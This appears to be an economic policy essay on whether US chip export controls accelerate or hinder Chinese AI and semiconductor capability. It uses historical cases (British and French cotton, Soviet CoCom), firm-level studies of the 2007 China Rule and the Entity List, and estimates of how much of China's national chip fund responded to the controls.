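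A denied country can regain the compute it would have had without denial and still trail the leading country. Suppose the leader has four times that counterfactual level, and so 20 times what the denied country has just after the cut. If the leader's compute doubles every year, like the counterfactual, the leader still has four times as much when the denied country regains its counterfactual level after 7.2 years. The denied country catches up with the leader only after 13.4 years. If the leader's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as the denied country's does, the ratio stays at 20 to 1. If it triples every year, the ratio reaches about 75 to 1 after 7.2 years.

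Denial leaves the country with less compute than it would otherwise have had until that point, and more afterward. The early shortfall matters for an AI halt that takes effect before then.

### Where scarcity steers invention

The calculations so far assume that efficiency and domestic supply respond to denial. Economists study such responses in the theory of directed technical change, which concerns how the supply and price of inputs affect what people invent. In 1932 John Hicks argued that when an input becomes relatively expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, asked whether scarcity also leads to more technological progress overall.

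In Acemoglu's main model, a firm develops a technology, sells it to producers, and keeps improving it until a further improvement would cost more than it brings in. A shortage of labour makes improvements more valuable, and so encourages them, if better technology takes over workers' tasks so that an extra worker adds less than before. The shortage discourages improvement if better technology makes each extra worker more productive, because there are fewer workers to use it. Many standard models of economic growth assume this second kind of technology. Even where a shortage encourages improvement, output can still fall because the economy has fewer workers.

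Acemoglu did not write about chips, but he notes that the mathematics is not specific to labour. In the formula for *C*, raising *A* by one unit adds E^a × K^b to capability, so it adds less when *K* is smaller. A new training method is therefore worth less to a developer with few chips. By Acemoglu's reasoning, a shortage of compute would by itself weaken the incentive to raise *A*, and any acceleration would have to come from something else, such as state money or a protected home market.

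That conclusion assumes that developers want as much capability as they can get. A developer with a fixed goal, such as matching a rival's existing model, has more reason to save compute when its price rises. If the compute for that job costs $10 million, a method that halves the amount needed saves $5 million. If scarcity triples the price, the same method saves $15 million. Followers often have a fixed goal because they can see what the leader has built. Scarcity may therefore encourage cheaper ways of matching known results more than it encourages advances beyond them.

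The American Civil War is an unusually clear test of how a shortage redirects invention. In 1860 the United States supplied 77 percent of Britain's raw cotton and India 17 percent. Then the Union navy blockaded Southern ports, and British mills had to use more Indian cotton, which was dirtier and had seeds that were harder to remove. *Necessity is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon 2014) compares patents for three types of machine that addressed these problems with patents for 19 other types of preparation and spinning technology. The three types' share of patents rose from around 4–6 percent before the war to more than 15 percent during it, then fell back to 6 percent by 1867. Mills wasted 19 to 30 percent less when using Indian cotton in 1868 than in 1862, so the new machines seem to have worked.

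Total patents for preparation and spinning also rose, while patents in other fields did not, so the shortage apparently did more than divert inventors from other work on spinning. Rapid invention reduced the damage, but the industry's output still fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of workers lost their jobs or had their hours cut.

British inventors mainly improved the use of Indian cotton, the input that had become relatively plentiful. The theory predicts this when one input can easily replace another. The nearest Chinese equivalent is adapting AI software to Huawei's chips. But India could send much more cotton during the war. Huawei's output of its newest AI systems was limited mainly by production capacity, according to minutes of a 2026 DeepSeek investor meeting described in Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Neither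 DeepSeek nor Liang had confirmed the minutes.

### Limits on what money can buy

Chipmaking magnifies small weaknesses because it has so many steps. Suppose a chip goes through 1,000 steps and a fault at any one of them ruins it. If each step succeeds 99.99 percent of the time, about 90 percent of the chips work. At 99.9 percent, only about 37 percent do. So a domestic tool can look nearly as good as a foreign one and still ruin a factory's output. A person familiar with the work told Fortune (2024) that engineers on at least one trial production line had to replace Chinese equipment with foreign machines to get reasonable output. Factories without EUV machines also need extra steps, which adds to the risk of faults.

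Foreign tools also help engineers learn, because a team that runs the best machines can see what good results look like and which problems others have already solved. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in October 2024 that American technologies and tools were "very good" and that competitors not under sanctions still had them, according to Fortune (2024). He added that sanctions had forced Huawei to develop its own. Rebuilding existing tools takes effort but mostly restores what the company had before.

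In the model, losing foreign help reduces what each unit of effort achieves. If each unit achieves a fifth less, the fourfold increase in effort needed to offset a halving of compute becomes fivefold, and if each unit achieves half as much, it becomes eightfold.

A government can also increase spending faster than firms can use the money well. Experienced engineers are scarce in the short run, so some of the extra money only raises their salaries. If each doubling of spending buys only 50 percent more useful work, quadrupling the useful work takes almost 11 times the spending. Fortune (2024) described the results of the first two rounds of China's national chip fund as mixed, with both scandals and successes such as SMIC.

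Liang described these limits in his July 2024 interview. Asked about fundraising, he said that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for all of DeepSeek's work and had a reserve of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. He also said that more investment did not mean more innovation, and that Chinese firms lacked confidence and did not know how to organise talented people. DeepSeek had plenty of money but too little compute, so more money would have helped little unless DeepSeek could spend it on chips.

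Liang's remark is fairly good evidence that chips were DeepSeek's main constraint, because he was admitting a weakness and had no plans to raise funds at the time. But it concerns only DeepSeek, which was unusually well funded, and money may well have been a problem elsewhere in Chinese AI.

Two years later, money had become a constraint too. In the 2026 minutes, Liang again called compute the biggest gap with the United States and said that DeepSeek had worked with about a twentieth of the computing power of leading American firms. The company had just raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in its first outside funding round, but he said that even if it had spent all of that on compute, it could not have afforded to train a model as large as the biggest American ones. This time he was speaking to investors, which gave him a reason to present the gap as one that money could narrow.

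DeepSeek was not completely cut off, either. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, the minutes quote Liang as saying the company could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

### French cotton spinning under blockade

The best historical evidence that a country can gain from losing access to foreign goods comes from France during the Napoleonic Wars. Britain had mechanised cotton spinning in the late eighteenth century, and French spinners could not compete. In 1806 Napoleon closed the Continent's ports to British goods. Smugglers still brought them in, but by longer and more expensive routes. The cost of trading with Britain rose much more in northern France than in the south, because Britain controlled the Mediterranean and could send goods through Spain.

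*Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2018) used this difference to study the effect of protection. Its difference-in-differences analysis compared changes in spinning capacity between regions where trade with Britain became much more expensive and regions where costs rose less. Capacity grew more in the better-protected regions. The fuller working paper (Juhász, 2015) reports that the French Empire's mechanical spindles increased from 380,000 in 1803 to about 1.4 million in 1812. Capacity per person grew more in a region at the 75th percentile of the rise in trade costs than in one at the 25th, and the gap was about as large as the average region's capacity per person in 1812.

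The gains lasted. Each extra spindle that a region had in 1812 because of protection was associated with about three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. Britain and France put tariffs on each other's cotton goods after the wars, which could explain part of the lasting gains. But French cotton exports also grew relative to British ones, so some French firms had evidently become competitive abroad.

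Several checks support the view that protection caused the growth. Wool spinning and leather tanning, whose products Britain and France traded less with each other, show no similar pattern. State favour does not explain the boom either, since Napoleon disliked the industry's dependence on imported cotton, taxed that cotton heavily and offered a million francs for a machine to spin flax instead. The comparison between regions is less informative about France as a whole, because some of the growth in the north may have replaced production in the south, where many regions stagnated and some mills went bankrupt.

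The French case differs from the chip controls because the blockade cut France off from British yarn, a product that competed with its own. Britain had separately banned the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers, and it kept those bans until 1843. Since before the Revolution, French firms and the state had tried to get round the bans by stealing designs and hiring British engineers. But in 1790 France still had only about 900 spinning jennies, an early type of spinning machine, against 18,000 in Britain, so the bans had not led to rapid adoption. Low French wages may also have slowed adoption, because a machine that saves labour is worth less where labour is cheap. Robert Allen, whose work Acemoglu discusses, favours that explanation.

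American policy restricts both finished goods and the machines that make them. The ban on Nvidia's best chips shelters Huawei from competition, much as the blockade sheltered French spinners. The ban on chipmaking tools resembles Britain's ban on exporting machines. Juhász's results support the idea that cutting off finished goods can help a domestic industry, but they do not show that cutting off machines can.

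French spinners were also adopting a technique that others had already perfected. A spinning jenny cost about seven weeks of a spinner's wages, so new firms could enter easily. Protection had no measurable effect on the share of newer machines in use, which suggests that protection spread known technology without bringing French mills closer to the most advanced technology.

In an interview with Smith (2018), *Testing the infant-industry argument*, Juhász warned that "infant-industry arguments really only work for countries not at the technology frontier". China meets that condition in advanced chipmaking. But she added that multinational firms now move technology and people between countries much more easily, which may let a country catch up faster without protection, though export controls close off much of that route.

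### Soviet microelectronics under CoCom

Western countries tried to deny the Soviet Union the technology itself. From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated export controls through a committee known as CoCom. Its lists covered computers, software, telecommunications equipment and machine tools. The Soviet Union responded with a huge effort to obtain Western technology. The KGB set up a directorate for this in 1963, and by the early 1980s about a thousand of its officers were working abroad to steal technology, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. Around 60 agents worked from the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley. American and West German firms also helped build the most advanced Soviet chip factory.

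The Soviet effort reduced the American lead in microelectronics but did not eliminate it. The US Defense Department calculated that the lead shrank from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. These figures are uncertain. In 1978 the official in charge of the department's export controls estimated that the controls contributed to a lead of only two to five years. Officials who wanted stricter enforcement also had a reason to emphasise how much the Soviets had gained by theft.

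If the Defense Department's figures are roughly right, much of the narrowing came from acquiring Western technology, so it is poor evidence that denial made Soviet engineers more inventive. We also can't credit CoCom with all of the remaining gap, because its controls let a lot of technology through. During the 1970s, members approved thousands of exceptions a year.

The article mostly blames the Soviet economy. Factory managers had to meet production quotas, and trying new technology put those quotas at risk. They had few commercial customers pressing them to improve and often lacked suppliers for new materials and parts. Some chemical plants depended so heavily on foreign help that managers asked British exporters to rewrite an instruction to open a valve, specifying that the valve be turned three times counterclockwise with both hands.

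Copying also kept the Soviet Union behind, because by the time its engineers had reproduced a Western factory, Western firms had developed newer technology. A country that takes five years to copy each new generation stays five years behind unless it learns to copy faster or to develop the next generation itself. Cotton-spinning machines improved in the same period too, but French mills could stay in business with older types. The Soviet Union could not rely on older weapons and computers in the same way, because their value depended on how they compared with American ones.

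China is much better than the Soviet Union was at putting foreign technology to use, as its solar and battery industries show. *Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes from this, and from the success of Huawei and DeepSeek, that the controls may be improving China's technological capability. The contrast is a good reason to expect China to recover more of what it loses than the Soviet Union did. But Chinese firms used the same strengths when they could buy foreign chips and tools freely, so they would have raised China's capability even without the controls.

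## Studies of Chinese firms cut off from American goods

Economists compare Chinese firms that lost access to American goods with similar firms that kept it, to separate the effect of denial from progress China would have made anyway. The most careful comparison concerns a 2007 rule, long before the ZTE case. Studies of the Entity List deal more directly with current controls, but they disagree about whether sanctioned firms invent more or less.

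Most of these studies use difference-in-differences, the method Juhász applied to French cotton spinning. Suppose research spending at affected firms rises from 100 to 180 over several years, while spending at unaffected firms rises from 100 to 140. The method attributes 40 of the 80 points to the export controls, assuming that spending at the affected firms would otherwise have risen by the same amount as at the others.

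### The China Rule of 2007

From June 2007, American exporters needed a licence to send certain goods to China if they knew, or should have known, that the buyer would put them to military use. A draft published in July 2006 had covered 77 product categories. After reviewing the goods' military value, the volume of American exports and the supply from other countries, officials dropped 18 categories and controlled the other 59.

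Liu and colleagues treated a Chinese firm as affected if it had imported anything in the 59 controlled categories before 2007. They compared these firms with ones that had imported something in the 18 dropped categories but nothing in the 59. They followed about 10,400 firms up to 2013. Their estimates allow for lasting differences between firms, for anything that affected a whole county in a given year, and for separate trends among firms that started out with more research or faster sales growth.

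The controlled categories included jet engines, lathes, optical fibre and telephone switches, and those dropped from the 2006 draft included textile machinery, diagnostic reagents and gear-cutting machines. Both groups of firms bought specialised foreign goods that American officials had considered controlling, so they resemble each other more than importers resemble Chinese firms in general. The draft had also threatened the comparison firms' supplies, so if some of them did more research to prepare for a ban, the estimates are too low.

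Most civilian sales remained legal. But American exporters, especially smaller ones, had trouble tracing their customers' military ties, and many gave up sales that might have exposed them to penalties. Imports of the controlled goods fell sharply, while research and patenting rose relative to the comparison group:

| Outcome | Share of firms with any, before 2007 | Change in that share | Change in amount |
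|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled goods imported from the US | 27% | −18.2 points | −89.5% |
| Controlled goods imported from all countries | 53% | −10.1 points | −55.4% |
| Research spending | 32% | +3.6 points | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | 12% | +2.8 points | +41.3% |
| Applications related to controlled goods | 2% | +1.1 points | +65.1% |
| Suppliers' applications related to controlled goods | 2% | +4.4 points | +361% |

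The percentages in the last column are easy to misread because most firms reported no research and filed no patents. Liu and colleagues put each firm's figures on a scale that works like a logarithm but allows zeros, averaged them, and converted the result back. A firm that goes from nothing to a modest research budget raises this average far more than a firm that adds the same sum to a large budget, so the 49.1 percent does not mean that the affected firms' total research spending rose by half. If the firms that newly reported research spent about as much as those already doing it, they alone would account for roughly two thirds of the estimated effect.

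The 41.3 percent rise in patent applications added about one per firm every ten years to a baseline of about one every four years. The 361 percent rise was among Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods. Their related applications went from about 0.02 per firm a year to about 0.09, or about 95 extra applications a year across the 1,321 affected suppliers. The suppliers' total patenting and research spending did not change measurably, so they may have redirected existing work toward the controlled goods.

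Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis for importing firms with two other methods. The first paired each affected firm with an unaffected one of similar size, productivity and research history, and the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant. The second weighted the unaffected firms so that their combined earlier trend matched that of the affected firms. The rise in total patents was then no longer significant, probably because this method could use only about a third of the data. The rise in patents related to the controlled goods remained significant under both methods. Granted patents also rose, which is some evidence that the firms were not merely copying, since Chinese law requires an invention to be new worldwide.

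The supplier result matters most for self-reliance, but it is less reliable than the results for importers. Liu and colleagues identified suppliers from tax invoices that begin in 2014, then assumed that the same firms had been suppliers all along. These records would include firms that won customers with a good substitute developed after 2007, but might miss firms that tried and failed.

The study defines the affected and comparison suppliers by what they make, so the two groups also work in different industries. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, cite research on a Chinese patenting boom from 2007 to 2011, in which makers of telecoms equipment and computers outpaced other industries. Both products are on the controlled list and neither is among the dropped categories, so part of the boom could look like an effect of the rule. This is less of a worry for the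 importing firms, because the paired comparison allows for separate industry trends and still shows that they filed more patents.

### Research spending after an Entity List listing

Unlike the 2007 rule, which covered particular products, the Entity List names particular firms, and the US government presumes it will refuse most of their licence applications.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, found that sanctioned manufacturers raised their research intensity (research spending relative to the size of the business) by 16.58 percent in the year after listing. The researchers attribute the increase, which was larger at state-owned enterprises, to government subsidies, changes in inventories and a greater willingness to take risks. However, the sanctioned firms' innovation output barely changed or fell.

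Hayakawa and Yang studied similar companies and found no significant change in research spending. Hu and colleagues may have found a rise partly because they measured research intensity, which is research spending divided by total assets and so rises when assets fall. In Hayakawa and Yang's main estimates, sanctioned firms' assets fell by about 6 percent. With constant research spending, that would raise research intensity by 6.4 percent, less than half of the rise that Hu and colleagues report. Assets would have had to fall by 14 percent to explain the whole rise. Hayakawa and Yang did not find a significant fall in assets when they used another method, so falling assets are at best a plausible partial explanation.

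The two research teams also chose their comparison firms differently. Hayakawa and Yang paired each sanctioned firm with an unsanctioned one of similar productivity, capital, ownership and subsidies. By their account, Hu and colleagues did not correct for the ways in which Washington's targets differ from other firms. Hu and colleagues also estimated that research spending itself had risen, but without that correction the estimate is hard to interpret.

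Growth in research spending after a listing can easily mislead, as Huawei's case shows. Its spending rose from 131.6 billion yuan in 2019, the year it was listed, to 161.5 billion in 2022, or about 7 percent a year. But between 2015 and 2018 it had grown by about 19 percent a year, from 59.6 billion to 101.5 billion. Huawei's research intensity, its research spending as a share of sales, also became unusually high after the listing, partly because sales fell.

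### More patents, fewer patents and worse patents

Studies that count patents disagree even on whether listing raises or lowers patenting. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025) reported in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* that listing increased patent applications by about 66 percent. But they misread their estimate of 0.66, which is a difference in logarithms and corresponds to a rise of about 94 percent. Either figure is based on only 30 sanctioned companies.

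*Trading Quality for Quantity?* (2025) also reports that sanctioned manufacturers filed more applications but of lower quality, judged by how many won fast-track approval. The decline was concentrated in state-owned enterprises and in technologies that Chinese industrial policy did not favour.

In the World Bank working paper *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) found that sanctioned firms filed 9.9 percent fewer patents. The fall was 14.0 percent when the researchers weighted each patent by how often later patents cited it.

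The choice of comparison firms probably explains much of the conflict. Zhang and colleagues compared sanctioned companies, most of them in technology, with publicly traded firms in nearly every other industry. They allowed for lasting differences between firms and for nationwide changes from year to year, but not for faster growth in technology industries. Cao and colleagues compared each sanctioned firm with a firm in the same sector with a similar patenting history, and they allowed for changes specific to each sector and year. If technology firms in general were filing more patents, only Zhang and colleagues would count that growth as an effect of the list.

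The timing of the increase also raises doubts. Zhang and colleagues found a significant rise in the year of listing, although research usually takes longer than that to produce a patent. The firms may have filed applications for work they had already done, or their patenting may have been growing faster before Washington listed them. Zhang and colleagues found no earlier divergence, but with a sample of 30 companies they could easily have missed it.

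The studies also counted different kinds of patent. Zhang and colleagues' main measure includes all patent applications, and only about half of the applications in their sample are for invention patents, which have to meet a higher standard. Cao and colleagues counted only invention patents.

Another likely reason is that the sanctioned firms differed between the studies. Cao and colleagues traced the entire decline to firms that had worked with American inventors before the sanctions, while firms without American partners filed more patents than before. For illustration, if listing cut patenting by 30 percent at firms with American partners and raised it by 10 percent at the rest, a sample split evenly between the two would show an average fall of 10 percent. A sample in which only one firm in five had American partners would show an average rise of 2 percent. Both studies could therefore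 be right about the firms they covered.

### Smaller firms that survive

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) examines company accounts instead of research. Relative to comparable firms, sanctioned firms' revenue fell by 58 percent on average, their total assets by 36 percent and their staff by 33 percent. Their solvency did not change significantly. The revenue loss grew from 35 percent in the first year to 82 percent by the fifth, though the fifth-year figure covers only firms that Washington had listed before 2020.

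The solvency finding provides little evidence about how many firms fail. Only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese organisations on the list had enough data to be included, and each needed at least three years of accounts after listing. The sample would therefore leave out any firm that closed soon after it was listed.

These losses make research spending as a share of revenue still harder to interpret. A firm that lost 58 percent of its revenue and kept its research budget constant would more than double that share. Zhang and colleagues used this ratio to support their finding that sanctioned firms put more into research.

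Hayakawa and Yang estimate much less financial damage and find no significant change in income. They counted listed affiliates of a sanctioned group as sanctioned, although the American licence rules did not automatically apply to those affiliates. This may have diluted the estimated effect. *Trading Quality for Quantity?* also counts affiliates this way, treating 14 listed subsidiaries of the aircraft maker AVIC as sanctioned.

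The main features of the six studies are these:

| Study | Sanctioned firms | Years | Comparison firms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Publicly traded manufacturers | 2013–2022 | Other such manufacturers | Research intensity up 16.58% |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Publicly traded manufacturers and IT firms, with affiliates | 2015–2022 | Similar firms, paired one to one | No significant change in research spending |
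| Zhang and colleagues | 30 publicly traded companies | 2017–2022 | Publicly traded firms outside finance | More patent applications |
| *Trading Quality for Quantity?* | Publicly traded manufacturers, with affiliates | 2015–2023 | Other such manufacturers | More applications, lower quality |
| Cao and colleagues | Firms that patent regularly, with affiliates | 2006–2021 | Firms in the same sector with similar patenting | Patents down 9.9%, or 14.0% adjusted for quality |
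| Albertson and colleagues | 149 public and private firms | 2012–2024 | Similar untreated firms | Revenue down 58% |

Most of these periods overlap with the tariff war that began in 2018, and economists disagree about the effect of tariffs too. *Market Contraction and Innovation Divergence* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that a 10-percentage-point rise in American tariffs reduced Chinese firms' patent filings by 10.88 percent and their research spending by 9.51 percent. Higher tariffs also made their patents less similar to recent American ones. *The Effect of the U.S.–China Trade War on Chinese Corporate Innovation* (Li, Liu and Yuan, 2025) instead links higher tariffs to more research spending, which it attributes to firms trying to escape tougher competition. Neither result shows the effect of denial, because tariffs reduce what a firm can sell, while export controls reduce what it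 can buy. But a study of the Entity List that does not account for tariffs may attribute their effect to the list.

### From firms to the country

Even a correct estimate for the affected firms need not equal the gain or loss for China. Suppose two equally large groups of firms each do 100 units of research and would each do 150 a few years later without the controls. Three possible responses show the difficulty:

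| Response to the controls | Affected firms | Unaffected firms | Estimated effect | National gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected firms do more research | 170 | 150 | 20 | 20 |
| Affected firms hire researchers away from the others | 160 | 140 | 20 | 0 |
| All firms do more research | 170 | 170 | 0 | 40 |

These studies compare Chinese firms that were cut off from American goods with Chinese firms that were not, so they don't measure the change in the country's total research. If the affected firms only hire researchers away from the others, the estimate is the same as if they had added to the country's research. If all firms increase their research equally, the estimate is zero, even though the country gains most in that case.

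Some evidence suggests that resources shifted toward sanctioned firms. Hayakawa and Yang found that government subsidies to these firms rose by about 23 percent in the year they were listed, mainly for firms under the stricter licensing policy. That money may have come from other firms, unrelated public spending or new borrowing. Albertson and colleagues describe a similar pattern in research on Russia, where the state supported sanctioned firms with loans and contracts while other firms found credit harder to get. Cao and colleagues found a modest fall in patenting among unsanctioned Chinese firms in the same technology fields as sanctioned ones. Competition for researchers or the loss of American partners could have caused this fall.

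There is also evidence that unsanctioned firms responded, which would make the estimates too low. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of trade policy uncertainty on R&D investment*, found that publicly traded Chinese firms invested more in research when trade policy became less certain. Firms that feared being sanctioned may therefore have reacted much as sanctioned ones did. Hayakawa and Yang acknowledge that their null result could reflect similar changes in both groups.

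Washington does not choose its targets at random, either. Hayakawa and Yang found that productive and heavily subsidised firms were more likely to be listed. In Zhang and colleagues' data, a typical sanctioned company had, before its listing, filed more than three times as many patents as a typical comparison company. Zhang and colleagues argue that firms could hardly predict a listing, but unpredictable timing does not make the choice of firm random. If Washington lists firms because they are advancing quickly, their continued advance can look like a result of the listing. The opposite bias is also possible, because a firm listed after an exceptionally good year may slow down even without sanctions.

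Patents are a closer measure of capability than research spending, but firms file applications before anyone knows whether the invention will work reliably or sell. Chinese subsidies have at times rewarded applications directly, which encourages firms to split an idea into several filings or to patent minor changes. Citations help identify the more important patents, but they take years to accumulate. Patents also miss much of what matters in chipmaking and AI, because factories keep many process improvements secret and AI developers often publish their methods or keep them to themselves. A 41 percent rise in applications could therefore reflect much better technology or hardly any improvement.

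The goods controlled in 2007 were also easier to do without than advanced chips are today. Many were standard industrial products, and affected firms' imports of the controlled goods from countries other than the United States did not fall significantly in value. Firms could still buy other American technology, and some qualified for a programme that exempted trusted civilian buyers. Affected firms' sales fell by about 3.4 percent, far less than the 58 percent loss that Albertson and colleagues found at sanctioned firms. The firms affected by the 2007 controls thus had a reason to innovate and mostly had the money and outside help to do so. A firm sanctioned today may have a stronger reason to innovate but far less money and outside help.

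### Whether supplier invention becomes capability

Someone who thinks the controls speed up China can accept these limits and still answer that capability comes from years of engineering at many firms, often long before it appears in finished products. The suppliers in the 2007 study fit this description, since they filed more patents for the goods Washington had restricted, and the increase lasted until the data end in 2013. Importers' purchases of those goods from all foreign countries fell by more than half, but their sales barely fell, so some may have found usable Chinese substitutes.

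Evidence from the Entity List also offers some support for the argument. Cao and colleagues used patent citations to map which technology fields draw on which others. They found that patenting rose modestly in fields that supply ideas to the sanctioned ones, although it fell at the sanctioned firms.

These findings are a good reason not to dismiss the extra effort as waste, but they don't establish that it raised capability sooner. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the new patents led to lasting technological upgrading or large gains in productivity. Importers, whose capital shrank by about 6 percent, could also have coped by keeping old machines longer, since many of the controlled goods were equipment that lasts for years.

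Cao and colleagues also found that patenting fell in fields that use the sanctioned technologies. Toolmakers supply the chip industry, and AI developers use its chips. If the same pattern holds there, the controls would encourage invention at toolmakers but hold back AI developers, at least until Chinese factories can supply them with enough good chips.

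## How much Chinese investment would have happened without the controls

Studies of individual firms cannot give a national total. Another approach is to look for spending that China's plans from before the controls do not explain. When the United States cut ZTE off from American technology in April 2018, China had been setting targets for replacing foreign technology for 12 years.

### Plans made before ZTE

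In early 2006 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a 15-year programme for science and technology. Its goals for 2020 included raising research spending above 2.5 percent of GDP and cutting reliance on foreign technology to 30 percent or less, according to China Daily's *China maps out plan for science development* (2006). *China's 15-year science and technology plan* (Cao, Suttmeier and Simon, 2006) describes a commitment to "indigenous innovation" and to leading positions in new industries. The National Research Council's *China's Medium- and Long-Term Plan* (2012) lists the programme's "megaprojects", which included chip manufacturing, large aircraft and nuclear reactors. According to Gregory Allen's study for CSIS, the programme explicitly sought self-sufficiency in semiconductors, though with less money than later plans.

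China's statistics bureau later put research spending in 2020 at 2.4 percent of GDP, just under the goal China had set in 2006. So the controls of 2018 to 2020 did not lift total research spending above that goal. But chip research is a small part of the total, so a large increase in it could easily go unnoticed.

The chip industry got its own guideline in June 2014. China Daily (2014) reported that the State Council would set up a leading group of high officials and a national investment fund to help Chinese chip firms catch up faster. Adam He's *Will new policy in China trigger big changes?* gives the revenue target as 350 billion yuan in 2015, then growth of more than 20 percent a year until 2020, which would bring annual revenue to at least 870 billion yuan. According to *China Aggressively Targets Support for its Domestic Semiconductor Industry* (2016), by the law firm King & Spalding,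 the guideline aimed for domestic factories to supply half of China's chips by 2020, and provincial funds offered tens of billions of dollars on top of the national fund.

In September 2015 a government advisory body led by a vice premier added detail. The State Strategic Advisory Committee's *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025* (2015) projected that Chinese-made chips would meet 49 percent of domestic demand in 2020 and 75 percent in 2030. It also set targets for chipmaking tools, which Allen lists with their deadlines:

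| Target for domestic tools | Deadline |
|---|---|
| 50% of tools for 90–32 nanometre nodes | 2020 |
| 50% of 90-nanometre lithography machines | 2020 |
| 30% of tools for 20–14 nanometre nodes | 2025 |
| Production of immersion lithography machines | 2025 |
| Production of EUV lithography machines | 2030 |

An English translation of the roadmap gives 50 percent, not 30, for the 20–14 nanometre tools. The EUV target is the strongest evidence, because the committee set it almost four years before the Dutch government cancelled SMIC's licence to import an EUV machine. The committee also recommended enlarging the national chip fund or setting up "phase II and phase III funds", and Beijing later set up both funds.

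AI received similar attention. In November 2016 China's State Council (2016) issued a five-year plan for emerging industries that set numerical goals for several of them. In July 2017 it published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

These documents are strong evidence that Beijing wanted domestic chips, tools and AI before 2018, but weaker evidence of what it would have spent, because Chinese planners often miss their targets or move them. According to Tom's Hardware, the government extended the chip part of Made in China 2025 to 2030 and then to 2040. Without the controls, it might never have spent some of the money it planned to.

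The 2006 and 2014 plans may also have been ambitious partly because of earlier, milder denial. Long before ZTE, American policy was to sell China older chipmaking tools and keep the advanced ones for allies. A 2002 US government review stated this explicitly, according to CSIS, and the China Rule followed in 2007. Plans from before 2018 therefore show what China might have done without the recent controls, but not what it would have done if it had always been able to buy whatever it wanted.

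### What changed after April 2018

Beijing's headline goal for chip self-sufficiency has hardly changed. In 2026, a group of 13 Chinese chip executives proposed a target of 80 percent for the new five-year plan period, which ends in 2030 (TrendForce, 2026). The 2015 roadmap had projected 75 percent for the same year, though the two documents may define self-sufficiency differently.

The executives' proposal also goes further by calling for test production lines for 7-nanometre chips that use only domestic tools. The 2015 committee had a more open industry in mind. It recommended policies for the "introduction, digestion, and absorption" of technology, and it hoped that Chinese tools and materials would enter international supply chains. Planners can concentrate on the steps where domestic firms are strongest if they expect to keep buying foreign machines. Otherwise, they have to pay for every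 step, including those where China is furthest behind.

According to Tom's Hardware, state chip funding also shifted, from basic manufacturing capacity under the fund set up in 2014 to tools and a complete domestic supply chain under its successors. CSET found that most of the national fund's investment in toolmakers came from its second phase, which began in 2019. That timing fits a response to the US restrictions on ZTE, but it also fits the 2015 roadmap, whose first deadlines for tools fell in 2020.

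Investments made before the Biden administration's controls may still have been responses to earlier restrictions. Allen mentions that Naura, the toolmaker, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, "even before" those controls. But ZTE, Huawei and SMIC had already lost American supplies by then, so the payment is weak evidence of what Beijing would have done without denial. The national fund's investment in AMEC, another toolmaker, is better evidence of a prior plan because it dates from 2015.

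Allen thinks China would probably have expanded its chip production massively whatever the United States did. He says the controls turned that expansion toward older nodes. There is better evidence that China changed what it bought and built than that it greatly changed how much it bought and built overall.

### Attributing the three chip funds

China's national chip fund gives a rough sense of the amounts in dispute. Reuters and TechNode (2024) report that its three phases had registered capital of 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, about 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The disagreement is over how much of the 344 billion was a response to the controls.

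Suppose first that denial began in October 2022, when Washington extended its controls from single firms to the whole country. The 2014 and 2019 funds then both predate it, and capital grew between them by a factor of 204.1/138.7, or 1.47. If it had grown by the same factor again, the 2024 fund would have been 204.1 × 1.47, or about 300 billion yuan. The actual fund was 344 billion, so the controls could account for the remaining 44 billion, or 13 percent of it.

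Now suppose that denial began with ZTE. The 2019 fund came a year later and may itself be part of the response, which leaves only the 2014 fund as a baseline. If every yuan above 138.7 billion counts as a reaction to American pressure, the controls account for 205 billion, or 60 percent, of the 2024 fund. Other baselines give other answers:

| What would have happened without the controls | Size of the 2024 fund (billion yuan) | Share of the actual fund left over |
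|---|---|---|
| Same size as the 2014 fund | 139 | 60% |
| Same size as the 2019 fund | 204 | 41% |
| Same increase in yuan as from 2014 to 2019 | 270 | 22% |
| Same percentage growth as from 2014 to 2019 | 300 | 13% |
| Growth in line with the chip output projected in 2015 | 359 | None |

Only the last row uses a growth figure that comes entirely from before ZTE. The 2015 roadmap projected that Chinese chip output would rise from $48.3 billion in 2015 to $85.1 billion in 2020 and $183.7 billion in 2030. Assuming steady growth after 2020, output would be about $125 billion in 2025, or 2.6 times its 2015 level. If the state had planned for its fund to grow in line with output, the 2024 fund would have been slightly larger than it was. However, the roadmap doesn't tie the fund to output in this way, and a maturing industry might need less state capital for each dollar of sales.

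The 60 percent figure is close to an upper limit, since it assumes that Beijing would never have enlarged the fund without American pressure, although its own advisers had suggested doing so in 2015. The 13 percent figure is too low if the denial of technology to ZTE influenced the 2019 fund, because the projected growth then includes a reaction to denial. Across all three funds, which total 687 billion yuan, the controls account for 39 percent of the money under the first assumption and 6 percent under the second.

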